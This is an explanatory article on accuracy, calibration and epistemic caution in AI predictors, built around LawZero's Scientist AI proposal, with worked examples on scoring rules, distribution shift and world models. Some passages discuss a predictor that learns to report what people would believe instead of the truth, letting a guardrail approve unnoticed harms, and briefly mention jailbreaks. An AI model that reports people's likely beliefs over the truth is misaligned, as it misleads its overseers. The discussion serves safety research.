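# Generalisation and epistemic caution in AI predictors trained for accuracy

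## What do accuracy, calibration and caution mean for a predictor?

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability that some statement is true. Weather services have published such probabilities for decades. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now want to build general predictors, which would give probabilities for questions as different as whether a drug will work and whether an action will hurt someone.

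A predictor's accuracy is how close its probabilities come to what turns out true. Its calibration is how well those probabilities match how often things turn out true, so about 70% of the statements it puts at 70% should be true. Caution means that it doesn't give a confident answer when the evidence leaves the question open. A predictor can easily have some of these properties without the others, and one that has all three on familiar questions can lose them on unfamiliar ones.

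### Hypotheses, evidence and chance

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to build a general predictor of this kind. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is a probability, 0.05. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, also computes probabilities, but of which piece of text comes next, so a falsehood that many people repeat can get a very high probability.

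A system's world model is what it has learned about how the world works and uses to make predictions. It might include, for example, the fact that falling air pressure tends to bring rain. LawZero holds that a predictor cannot be both accurate and efficient by memorising facts, and has to learn general principles such as Newton's law relating force to acceleration.

There are usually several world models that would fit the same data. The Bayesian approach, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, keeps all of them in play and gives each a weight. Call each candidate account of the world a hypothesis. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in (a coin from the bank is probably fair), and the posterior is its probability afterwards (after twenty heads in a row, probably not). Bayes' rule connects the two:

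$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(H) \times P(D \mid H)$$

The more probable a hypothesis $H$ made the data $D$, the more weight it gains. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests a prior that favours simplicity. Each hypothesis is written as a computer program and gets a prior weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length.

Suppose two theories of a storm fit every past record equally well, but one takes two more bits to write down. The shorter theory starts with four times the weight, and since the data do not separate them, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter theory puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 and the longer one puts it at 0.1, the Bayesian prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A system that had settled on the shorter theory alone would return 0.9. Bengio criticises ordinary training because it tends to settle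 on one theory in this way, which sometimes leads to confident errors. It does so because the training objective does not require the system to keep track of rival explanations. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that their system would instead average across two theories equally consistent with the past.

The doubt in that example is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or computation and could be reduced with more of either. A doctor who cannot tell which of two viruses a patient has can order a test. Whether a particular 300-digit number is prime has a fixed answer, so a system that gives a probability of 0.5 has not done enough computation. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process being predicted. Even after ten thousand rolls of a fair eight-sided die, each face has a one-in-eight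 chance of coming up next.

The boundary between the two is less firm than the names suggest. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on a choice of what to measure and what to ignore, even in games of chance. His example is roulette. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than the official odds did, so part of what had looked like pure chance was due to a lack of measurements.

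Most of the trouble arises under distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. For example, a network trained on Montreal's weather might be asked about Singapore's.

### Calibrated and uninformative

In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but people learn only the city's average rate of rain from her forecasts. Her colleague studies the pressure charts and gives a 90% chance on a quarter of days and a 10% chance on the rest. He is also calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second, which matches the overall rate (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3). But his forecasts also separate wet days from dry ones, a property statisticians call sharpness or refinement.

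The value of sharpness depends on the decision. Höltgen uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, getting wet without it causes 3, and the other outcomes cause none. Carrying the umbrella therefore minimises average annoyance whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Someone who follows the constant forecaster carries it every day and averages 0.70 units of annoyance a day, while someone who follows her colleague carries it only on the 90% days and averages 0.25.

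Calibration is a weak requirement by itself. It is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single forecast, and the choice of set matters. A predictor that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about sport can look calibrated when its forecasts on both are pooled.

### Scores that reward an honest probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, here a penalty, so lower is better. The oldest one still in wide use comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The Brier score is the squared difference $(r - y)^2$ between the reported probability $r$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

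Suppose the chance of rain really is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If he reports 0.95 to sound more decisive, it rises to 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725. For any true chance $p$ the expected penalty works out as

$$p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

and the forecaster controls only the squared term on the right, which vanishes when he reports exactly $p$. A scoring rule with this feature, under which reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score, is called proper (strictly proper, if every other report does worse).

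A small, reasonable-looking change can make a scoring rule improper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome, rather than its square, the forecaster does best by exaggerating. When the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

The Brier score also distinguishes the two forecasters in the rainy city. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the standard decomposition, in which the expected score equals the calibration error plus the irreducible uncertainty of the outcomes, minus a refinement term. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero and face the same uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The constant forecaster's refinement is zero, so she scores 0.21. Her colleague's is 0.12, so the colleague scores 0.09. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), this decomposition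 of the Brier score dates from 1963, and statisticians showed twenty years later that proper scores in general decompose the same way.

Because the two parts add up, a good total can hide poor calibration. Suppose a predictor returns 0.99 for a large set of statements of which 95% are true. Its error rate is five times the 1% its forecasts imply, which is a serious fault in anything that controls a risk. But its Brier score is about 0.049, and miscalibration contributes only 0.0016 of that. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) makes this point about complex models, which can reach a low penalty through high accuracy instead of good calibration. The same paper notes that common training objectives for neural networks are proper scores, so a network with enough data can be well calibrated, but a low score does not prove that it is.

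A proper score also rewards honest uncertainty only on the questions that somebody scores. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem showing that the average penalty is lowest when the forecast for each input matches the true probabilities, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. If no scored question is about Singapore, a network can give rain there a probability of 0.5 or 0.99 and get the same score.

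A predictor's good record is a guide to its performance on new questions only if they resemble the old ones. Höltgen calculates how often a lucky sample could hide poor calibration. If a predictor's average calibration error over a whole population of questions is 0.2, then at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 questions would show an error below 0.05. A test of that size is therefore good evidence about the population it was drawn from, but it cannot show that new questions belong to that population.

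### The truth, the ideal posterior and the trained predictor

A predictor can give a bad answer for two different reasons. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) provides notation to distinguish them. The truth, $P^*$, is the unknown set of probabilities that governs the world and the collection of data. The ideal posterior, $P_n$, is the exact Bayesian answer given a prior and a dataset of $n$ observations. The trained predictor, $Q$, is the network built in practice. It only approximates $P_n$, because exact Bayesian calculation over a rich set of hypotheses is infeasible.

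The gap between $Q$ and $P_n$ comes from limits in computation and training. The prior and the data already contain everything needed for the ideal answer, but the network has failed to extract it. In his essay, Bengio worries most that the network will assign negligible probability to a hypothesis that deserves a high posterior probability. Sampling hypotheses from the network will hardly ever produce that one, so the error tends to stay hidden.

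No amount of computation on the same data is guaranteed to close the gap between $P_n$ and $P^*$. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to too little data, a bad prior, or misspecification, which means that none of the hypotheses considered is true. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner will reach a wrong conclusion if its records are misleading.

Suppose a new compound damages the liver in 90% of patients, but the available trials are small and contradictory, so the ideal posterior for damage in the next patient is 0.5. A trained predictor that returns 0.98 is close to the truth only by luck, because nothing in its data supports that confidence. Now suppose instead that the trials were unrepresentative and all reassuring, so the ideal posterior is 0.01 and the trained predictor also returns 0.01. The predictor has done what it was trained to do, but patients will be harmed if doctors rely on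 its prediction.

Epistemic caution, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, concerns only the gap between $Q$ and $P_n$. A cautious predictor is not confident where the ideal posterior is not. By that standard, the answer of 0.98 is a failure and the answer of 0.01 is not. Similarly, they mostly use "accurate" to mean close to the ideal posterior, though an ordinary reader would expect it to mean close to the truth.

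### Where the question comes from

The proposal to make AI safe by building an honest predictor without goals came from a worry about agents, which are systems that act in the world to bring about outcomes. Training a system for outcomes can give it goals that nobody specified. Bengio began writing about the alternative in May 2023. In his 2024 essay, he proposed an AI that would consider many hypotheses and reject any action if even one plausible hypothesis predicted that it would cause major harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) developed the idea more fully under the name Scientist AI. This system has a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories, both with explicit uncertainty. Bengio created LawZero to develop it that June, according to Infobae's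 *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), with 30 million dollars in funding, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues followed in March 2026, and the formal argument followed that summer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the argument on 2 July as a mathematical case for a "disinterested" AI.

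The safety claim concerns a predictor used with a guardrail, which is a check that blocks an output when its predicted risk of harm is too high. The claim is that if training rewards the predictor only for matching the ideal posterior, and never for the effects of its answers, it is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm with the guardrail in place. This assumes that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error and that training does not favour them. In the limit case, where the trained predictor equals the ideal posterior, the claim is that the guarded system is safe as long as the guardrail keeps the added risk of harm, as estimated by the ideal posterior, below a chosen threshold.

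## Why can a predictor that was accurate in training fail on new inputs?

Training measures a predictor's error only on the inputs in the training data, so it cannot compare the predictor with the ideal posterior on every possible question. Each kind of input also counts in proportion to how often it occurs in that data. If only one training photograph in ten thousand shows snow, a predictor that misjudges every photograph of a snowy street can still have a very low average error, but it will do badly on street photographs taken in Montreal in January.

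### Rare in training, common in use

Write $e(x)$ for the predictor's error rate on inputs of kind $x$, and $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ for the share of such inputs in training and in use. The average error in use is then

$$E_{\text{use}} = \sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,e(x) \le w_{\max}\,E_{\text{train}}$$

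The fraction in the middle is the density ratio, $w(x)$, which measures how much more common an input is in use than in training. Its largest value is $w_{\max}$.

Suppose the predictor is wrong on 1 training input in 10,000, all its mistakes are on snowy streets, and snowy streets are 500 times as common in use as in training. Its error rate in use is then 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, or 5%, which is the worst case the bound allows. If the mistakes were instead spread evenly across all kinds of input, the error rate would stay at 1 in 10,000. The average training error is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which one holds.

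Some people deliberately search for inputs that make a predictor fail. A user who rephrases a forbidden request until a chatbot complies, for example, is looking for inputs that were rare in its safety training. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, counts these "jailbreaks" as an adversarial kind of distribution shift.

The bound assumes covariate shift, which means that only the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer to each input stays the same. Engineers who know the density ratio $w(x)$ can then correct for the shift by counting each training example $w(x)$ times, so that one snowy street counts as 500. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), the correction works if every kind of input that occurs in use has at least some minimum density in the training data.

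In practice the ratio is usually unknown and may have no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio is known or that it has a limit. When it has no limit, *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the ratio's tail, meaning how often inputs with very large ratios occur in use. In that paper's experiments, ordinary training sometimes beat the corrected version even when the correction used the true ratio, probably because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the corrected average. The paper cautions against relying on this in general.

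For an input that never occurred in training, the denominator of the ratio is zero and there is no bound. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) calculates what share of such inputs a system can tolerate. Suppose someone wants a guarantee that a predictor will answer at least 90% of questions and that at most 5% of its answers will be wrong. If 14.5% of the questions in use are of a kind that training never covered, the predictor can answer the other 85.5%, but to reach 90% it must also answer uncovered questions that make up 4.5% of the total. All of those answers could be wrong, and 4.5 out of 90 is exactly 5%. Above 14.5%, any procedure that rarely issues false guarantees must, in the worst case, refuse to issue one almost every time. Adding more training data of the kinds already covered does not change this threshold.

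### A bound with one unmeasurable term

Nobody can list every kind of image or email and compare how often each occurs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore looked for a bound built on quantities that people can estimate from samples. One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from the mail of existing users and now has to work for a new user. For any filter $h$ in the set of filters that training can choose from, they prove that

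$$\varepsilon_{\text{use}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error rate. (With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$ is the filter's error on the old users' mail, which engineers can measure because those users have marked their spam.

The divergence $d$ measures how much the two mailboxes differ for filters of this type. Any two filters disagree on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new mail. Half of $d$ is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of filters. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing which filter is right, so unlabelled mail from the new user is enough. Engineers can estimate $d$ by training a suitable classifier to tell old mail from new. If the classifier does no better than chance,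 $d/2$ is near zero. If it always succeeds, $d/2$ is 1 and the bound is useless, since no error rate exceeds 1.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on old and new mail that any single filter in the set could achieve. Suppose newsletters make up 30% of both mailboxes, and the old users want them but the new user considers them spam. Every filter must then misjudge the newsletters in one mailbox or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.3. The new user's unmarked mail does not reveal this disagreement. Estimating $\lambda$ usually requires at least some labelled data from the new setting (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020).

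The term $\lambda$ cannot be dropped because the proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the filter that achieves $\lambda$. The error of $h$ on the new mail is at most the error of $h^*$ there plus the rate at which the two filters disagree there. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the old mail plus half of $d$. On the old mail, the filters can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these up gives the bound, with the errors of $h^*$ on the old and new mail summing to $\lambda$. If that sum is large, the bound does not guarantee that $h$ will have a low error on the new mail.

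A popular method of adapting neural networks aims to reduce the first two terms. Engineers train the network to do well on the training inputs while representing training and new inputs so that they can't be told apart. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this backfires completely. The training inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 in the upper half of that range and 0 in the lower half. The new inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 in the lower half of that range and 0 in the upper half. A rule that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, gets everything right in both settings, so $\lambda$ is zero.

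Suppose the network now adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every input in use. Both sets then cover the range from 0 to 1 in the same way, so the divergence is zero. But a shifted input of 0.8 should get the answer 1 in training and 0 in use, and every other shifted input also has opposite answers in the two settings. Any rule with no errors in training is therefore wrong on every input in use. The network has reduced the two measurable terms to zero but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

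Even without the transformation, more than one rule fits the training data in this example. The rule "answer 1 for everything above −0.5" also makes no errors in training, but it is wrong on half the inputs in use.

### Many models with the same score

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that was not used in training (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). If those predictors behave differently on inputs from other sources, arbitrary details of training determine which behaviour users get.

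Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ (0.3 − 0.1) and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ (0.7 − 0.5). Yet the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fit the early data identically but gave peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting produced depended on its starting value of $D$.

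The data came from the same model that was being fitted, so misspecification played no part. The error arose because the data did not determine the height of the peak, but the fitted model returned a single height anyway. This is the kind of error that separates a trained predictor from the ideal posterior.

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than the epidemic model, and D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in them. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7%. Pixelated images may simply be harder, but the standard deviation also rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary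 images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. How well a copy handled pixelated images therefore depended partly on its random seed. A larger classifier first trained on a much bigger image collection was more accurate throughout, but accuracy still varied about twenty times as much between its copies on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones.

Calibration can vary in the same way. In another test, ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in how the last stage of training started. D'Amour and colleagues plotted the calibration of two copies, which was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth type that was not in the data. A hospital that checked calibration only on the first four types would have had no reason to prefer either network.

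D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well on the standard test, but some associated occupations with gender much more strongly than others. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. BERT is tiny beside current models, so these numbers don't show how large the effect is now, but training that scores only familiar inputs still doesn't determine which associations a model learns.

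A predictor can also fail because the training data favour a model that is wrong for the setting where it is used. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they judge to be cancerous. These marks help predict cancer in the training images, so the most accurate predictor on those images has to use them. That predictor is wrong for a clinic where the network examines the skin before any doctor has.

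### Pneumonia at another hospital

The best-documented case of such a shortcut comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

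A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first figure overstates how well it detected pneumonia within either system, where its AUC was 0.805 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on new NIH images. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images did, so recognising the hospital helped greatly in predicting the disease. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

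Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital system an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image were enough by themselves. Because the network could distinguish the two hospital systems so reliably, they are almost as far apart as two settings can be on Ben-David and colleagues' measure. Their bound therefore gives no useful limit on the error of a network trained in one and used in the other.

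Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients to isolate the effect of disease rates. Each set drew half its patients from each hospital system, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
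| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the lowest test score on data from the training hospitals had the highest score on data from Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal rates of disease, identifying the hospital did not help the network predict disease, and the gap between its scores at those hospitals and in Indiana nearly disappeared.

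The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Networks trained on a single hospital system showed no clear drop in Indiana but did worse at each other's hospitals. The NIH network scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. The labels may explain part of these drops, since the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Calibration worsened much more than ranking did. On a plot of actual against predicted rates, where a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1, the slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 across all the comparisons.

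A predictor can perform worse on new inputs even when they come from the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network for detecting COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays from one institution and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

### Reporting the truth or imitating people

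The same ambiguity can arise between an honest predictor and one that gives people the answers they would have believed anyway. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a system to report what it has worked out about the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes their starting example, a system that has learned to predict what a camera will show. If someone can tamper with the camera, footage of a diamond in a vault doesn't guarantee that the diamond is there.

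Suppose engineers now train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", using answers from people who have watched the footage. This training could produce a predictor that outputs whether the diamond is actually there, or one that outputs what a person would conclude from the footage. As long as the people labelling the footage are right, both predictors give the same answers and get the same score. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the first predictor outputs "no" while the second outputs "yes", because a person watching the footage would be fooled.

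In the other examples, engineers could fix the problem by adding the missing cases to the training data, but here that can make it worse. Suppose the training set contains 10,000 scenes, and in 10 of them a thief has fooled the people who label them. The honest predictor is marked wrong on those 10, while the imitator gets a perfect score. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it rewards honest probabilities about the label, and those 10 labels record false beliefs. Even an ideal Bayesian reasoner would move towards the imitator's answers if it treated every label as fact. A guardrail built on the imitator would approve any plan whose harm people would fail to notice.

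A language model learns to predict the text that its data-collection process will pick up, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares that process to a camera. If most of the collected text on a subject is wrong, the model can predict it very well by making the same mistakes.

Training data can also leave open how a predictor will treat its own influence on events. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider a question-answering system that learns from historical records of events its answers did not affect. Once the system is widely trusted, it could cause a rise in share prices by forecasting one, and a forecast of a fall could come true in the same way. Systems that would handle this very differently fit the historical records equally well, so the records cannot show whether a system will take its own influence into account.

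### Diverse data and simple causes

The usual reply is that training leaves fewer possible predictors than these examples suggest, because varied data rule out most shortcuts and a preference for simple causal explanations rules out many of the rest. In the epidemic example, more case counts from the first weeks would barely help separate $D$ from $\beta$, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would determine $D$, and $\beta$ could then be calculated from the growth rate. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists who advise governments use outside evidence of this sort.

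Bengio and colleagues apply the reply to honesty. Their system would record a sentence from a newspaper as a claim the newspaper made, and keep plain factual statements for direct measurements, computations, proofs and hypotheses. Whenever a source makes a claim, the system would have to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why the source made it. If a newspaper, a ferry company and a hundred residents all report that a river has frozen, the river having frozen would explain every report, while a separate explanation for each would take far longer to write down. Under Bengio's simplicity prior, an explanation that is 20 bits shorter starts with about a million times the weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect true statements to end up with the most weight, and expect direct measurements to teach the system how factual statements behave.

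This is a good argument when sources err independently, because then only the truth explains why they agree, but it is weaker when they share a mistake. The truth affects what people write only through what they believe. If a thousand authors learned the same error from the same textbook, the textbook is also a short causal explanation for their agreement. A good predictor of human writing also has to model both the world and people's beliefs about it, so the imitator may need very little beyond what the honest predictor already has.

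Simplicity can also favour the shortcut. Plaut describes an AI agent trained on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, the agent collected the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped over the obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. "Go right" is hardly more complicated than "get the coin", and in training both rules led to the same behaviour.

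More varied data would have fixed CoinRun only if the coin's position had varied. The X-ray networks learned from tens of thousands of patients in two hospital systems, and that variety created the shortcut, because the hospital was correlated with the disease. The shortcut disappeared when Zech and colleagues equalised the disease rates, which they could do because they already suspected that the network was using the hospital. Plaut doubts that anyone can anticipate every such case. In one of his examples, a robot learns to make coffee on otherwise empty worktops and later finds a vase in the way. Its training is equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Engineers can add vases to the training data once they think of them, but the world also changes after training ends.

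Bengio and colleagues assume that the factual explanation will prevail, and that the distinction between facts and claims will carry over to subjects where the system has seen few direct measurements. They present both as premises for experiments to check, not as proven results. They also accept that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which their method of questioning would miss.

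## Do trained models learn world models that hold in new situations?

A predictor is less likely to fail on new inputs if it has learned the rules that generate its data, because those rules often stay the same when the inputs change. LawZero expects accuracy and efficiency to push a predictor towards such rules, for example Newton's laws. Researchers have tested this idea on small networks in settings where they know the true rules, and have found some that predict very well but do badly when the task changes. Separate mathematical work proves that any agent that does well in enough different situations must have learned a model of its world.

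### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict the next direction in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

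The researchers took real pick-up and drop-off points and built three training sets. The first contained the shortest route between each pair of points, the second contained the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks through the city. On new pairs of points, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on the first set were the shortest possible.

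Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore added a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A network scores 1 if it always treats two such routes alike. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with a random legal one and letting the network continue from there.

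| Training routes | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per step | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Routes in the shortest-path training set average about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step affects at most about a third of them. The network trained on that set failed on nearly a third of its routes, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The network trained on random walks did far better, probably because its training routes already included places off any sensible route to the destination.

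Even so, Vafa and colleagues concluded that the random-walk network had no coherent map. The map they reconstructed from its routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a check, they reconstructed a second map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They examined the numbers the random-walk network computes at each step and found a much better map than its routes suggest. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from those numbers, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. The network also uses this information. When they overwrote the stored position with that of another intersection next to the destination, the network usually chose the move that would be right from there.

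They attribute the bad routes to the network storing thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. Late in a long route, with the destination still far off, the pattern for the taxi's true position becomes faint, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then outputs a move that is legal at that other intersection but may not be legal where the taxi is. Such situations, with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go, made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test, a density ratio of 54. This is therefore another case of inputs that are much more common in use than in training.

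When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of test routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This is convincing evidence that the network contains and uses a map. It's less convincing as a full explanation of the failures, since more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed. Vafa and colleagues had also found incoherent maps when they drew origins and destinations the same way as in the training set, which should have made very long routes less common.

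The defence does not apply to the shortest-path network. Only 12.7% of its intersections met the 90% standard, and it completed none of the detour routes. Yet on ordinary requests its routes were valid as often as the random-walk network's, so checking only those requests would not have shown which of the two had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues saw the same effect of training data in the board game Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games passed their tests and kept playing legal moves after forced detours, while a network trained on championship games failed immediately. They also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on a version of the same-place test that used pairs of clue sets allowing the same seating plans. The best model on that test scored 0.53. All of these models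 are now several generations old.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A street map is a collection of particular facts, so it isn't surprising that a network learns some of them badly. A physical law is a better test of LawZero's expectation, because it is short and applies to many tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. The transformer was extremely accurate, even on solar systems not in its training data. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

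Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a force. To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task, which was to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers supplied the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. If the network had been using forces to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough, but its answers were poor.

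They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. The software returned a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times. The examples therefore contained enough information to recover the law, for a system that represented the world in those terms.

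The force test is an example of a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A researcher invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world (in Othello, the position on the board), trains the network briefly on each one, and then looks at its answers to new inputs. If the network has learned the right world model, it should give matching answers for inputs in the same state, and should not consistently give matching answers for inputs in different states.

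Othello networks did poorly on this probe, although almost all their moves were legal. They tended to lump together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had been rewarded for legal moves, and it had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to make them.

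Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which colour held more squares. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one with no earlier training. A network that does poorly on the probe may therefore still have learned something it can use elsewhere.

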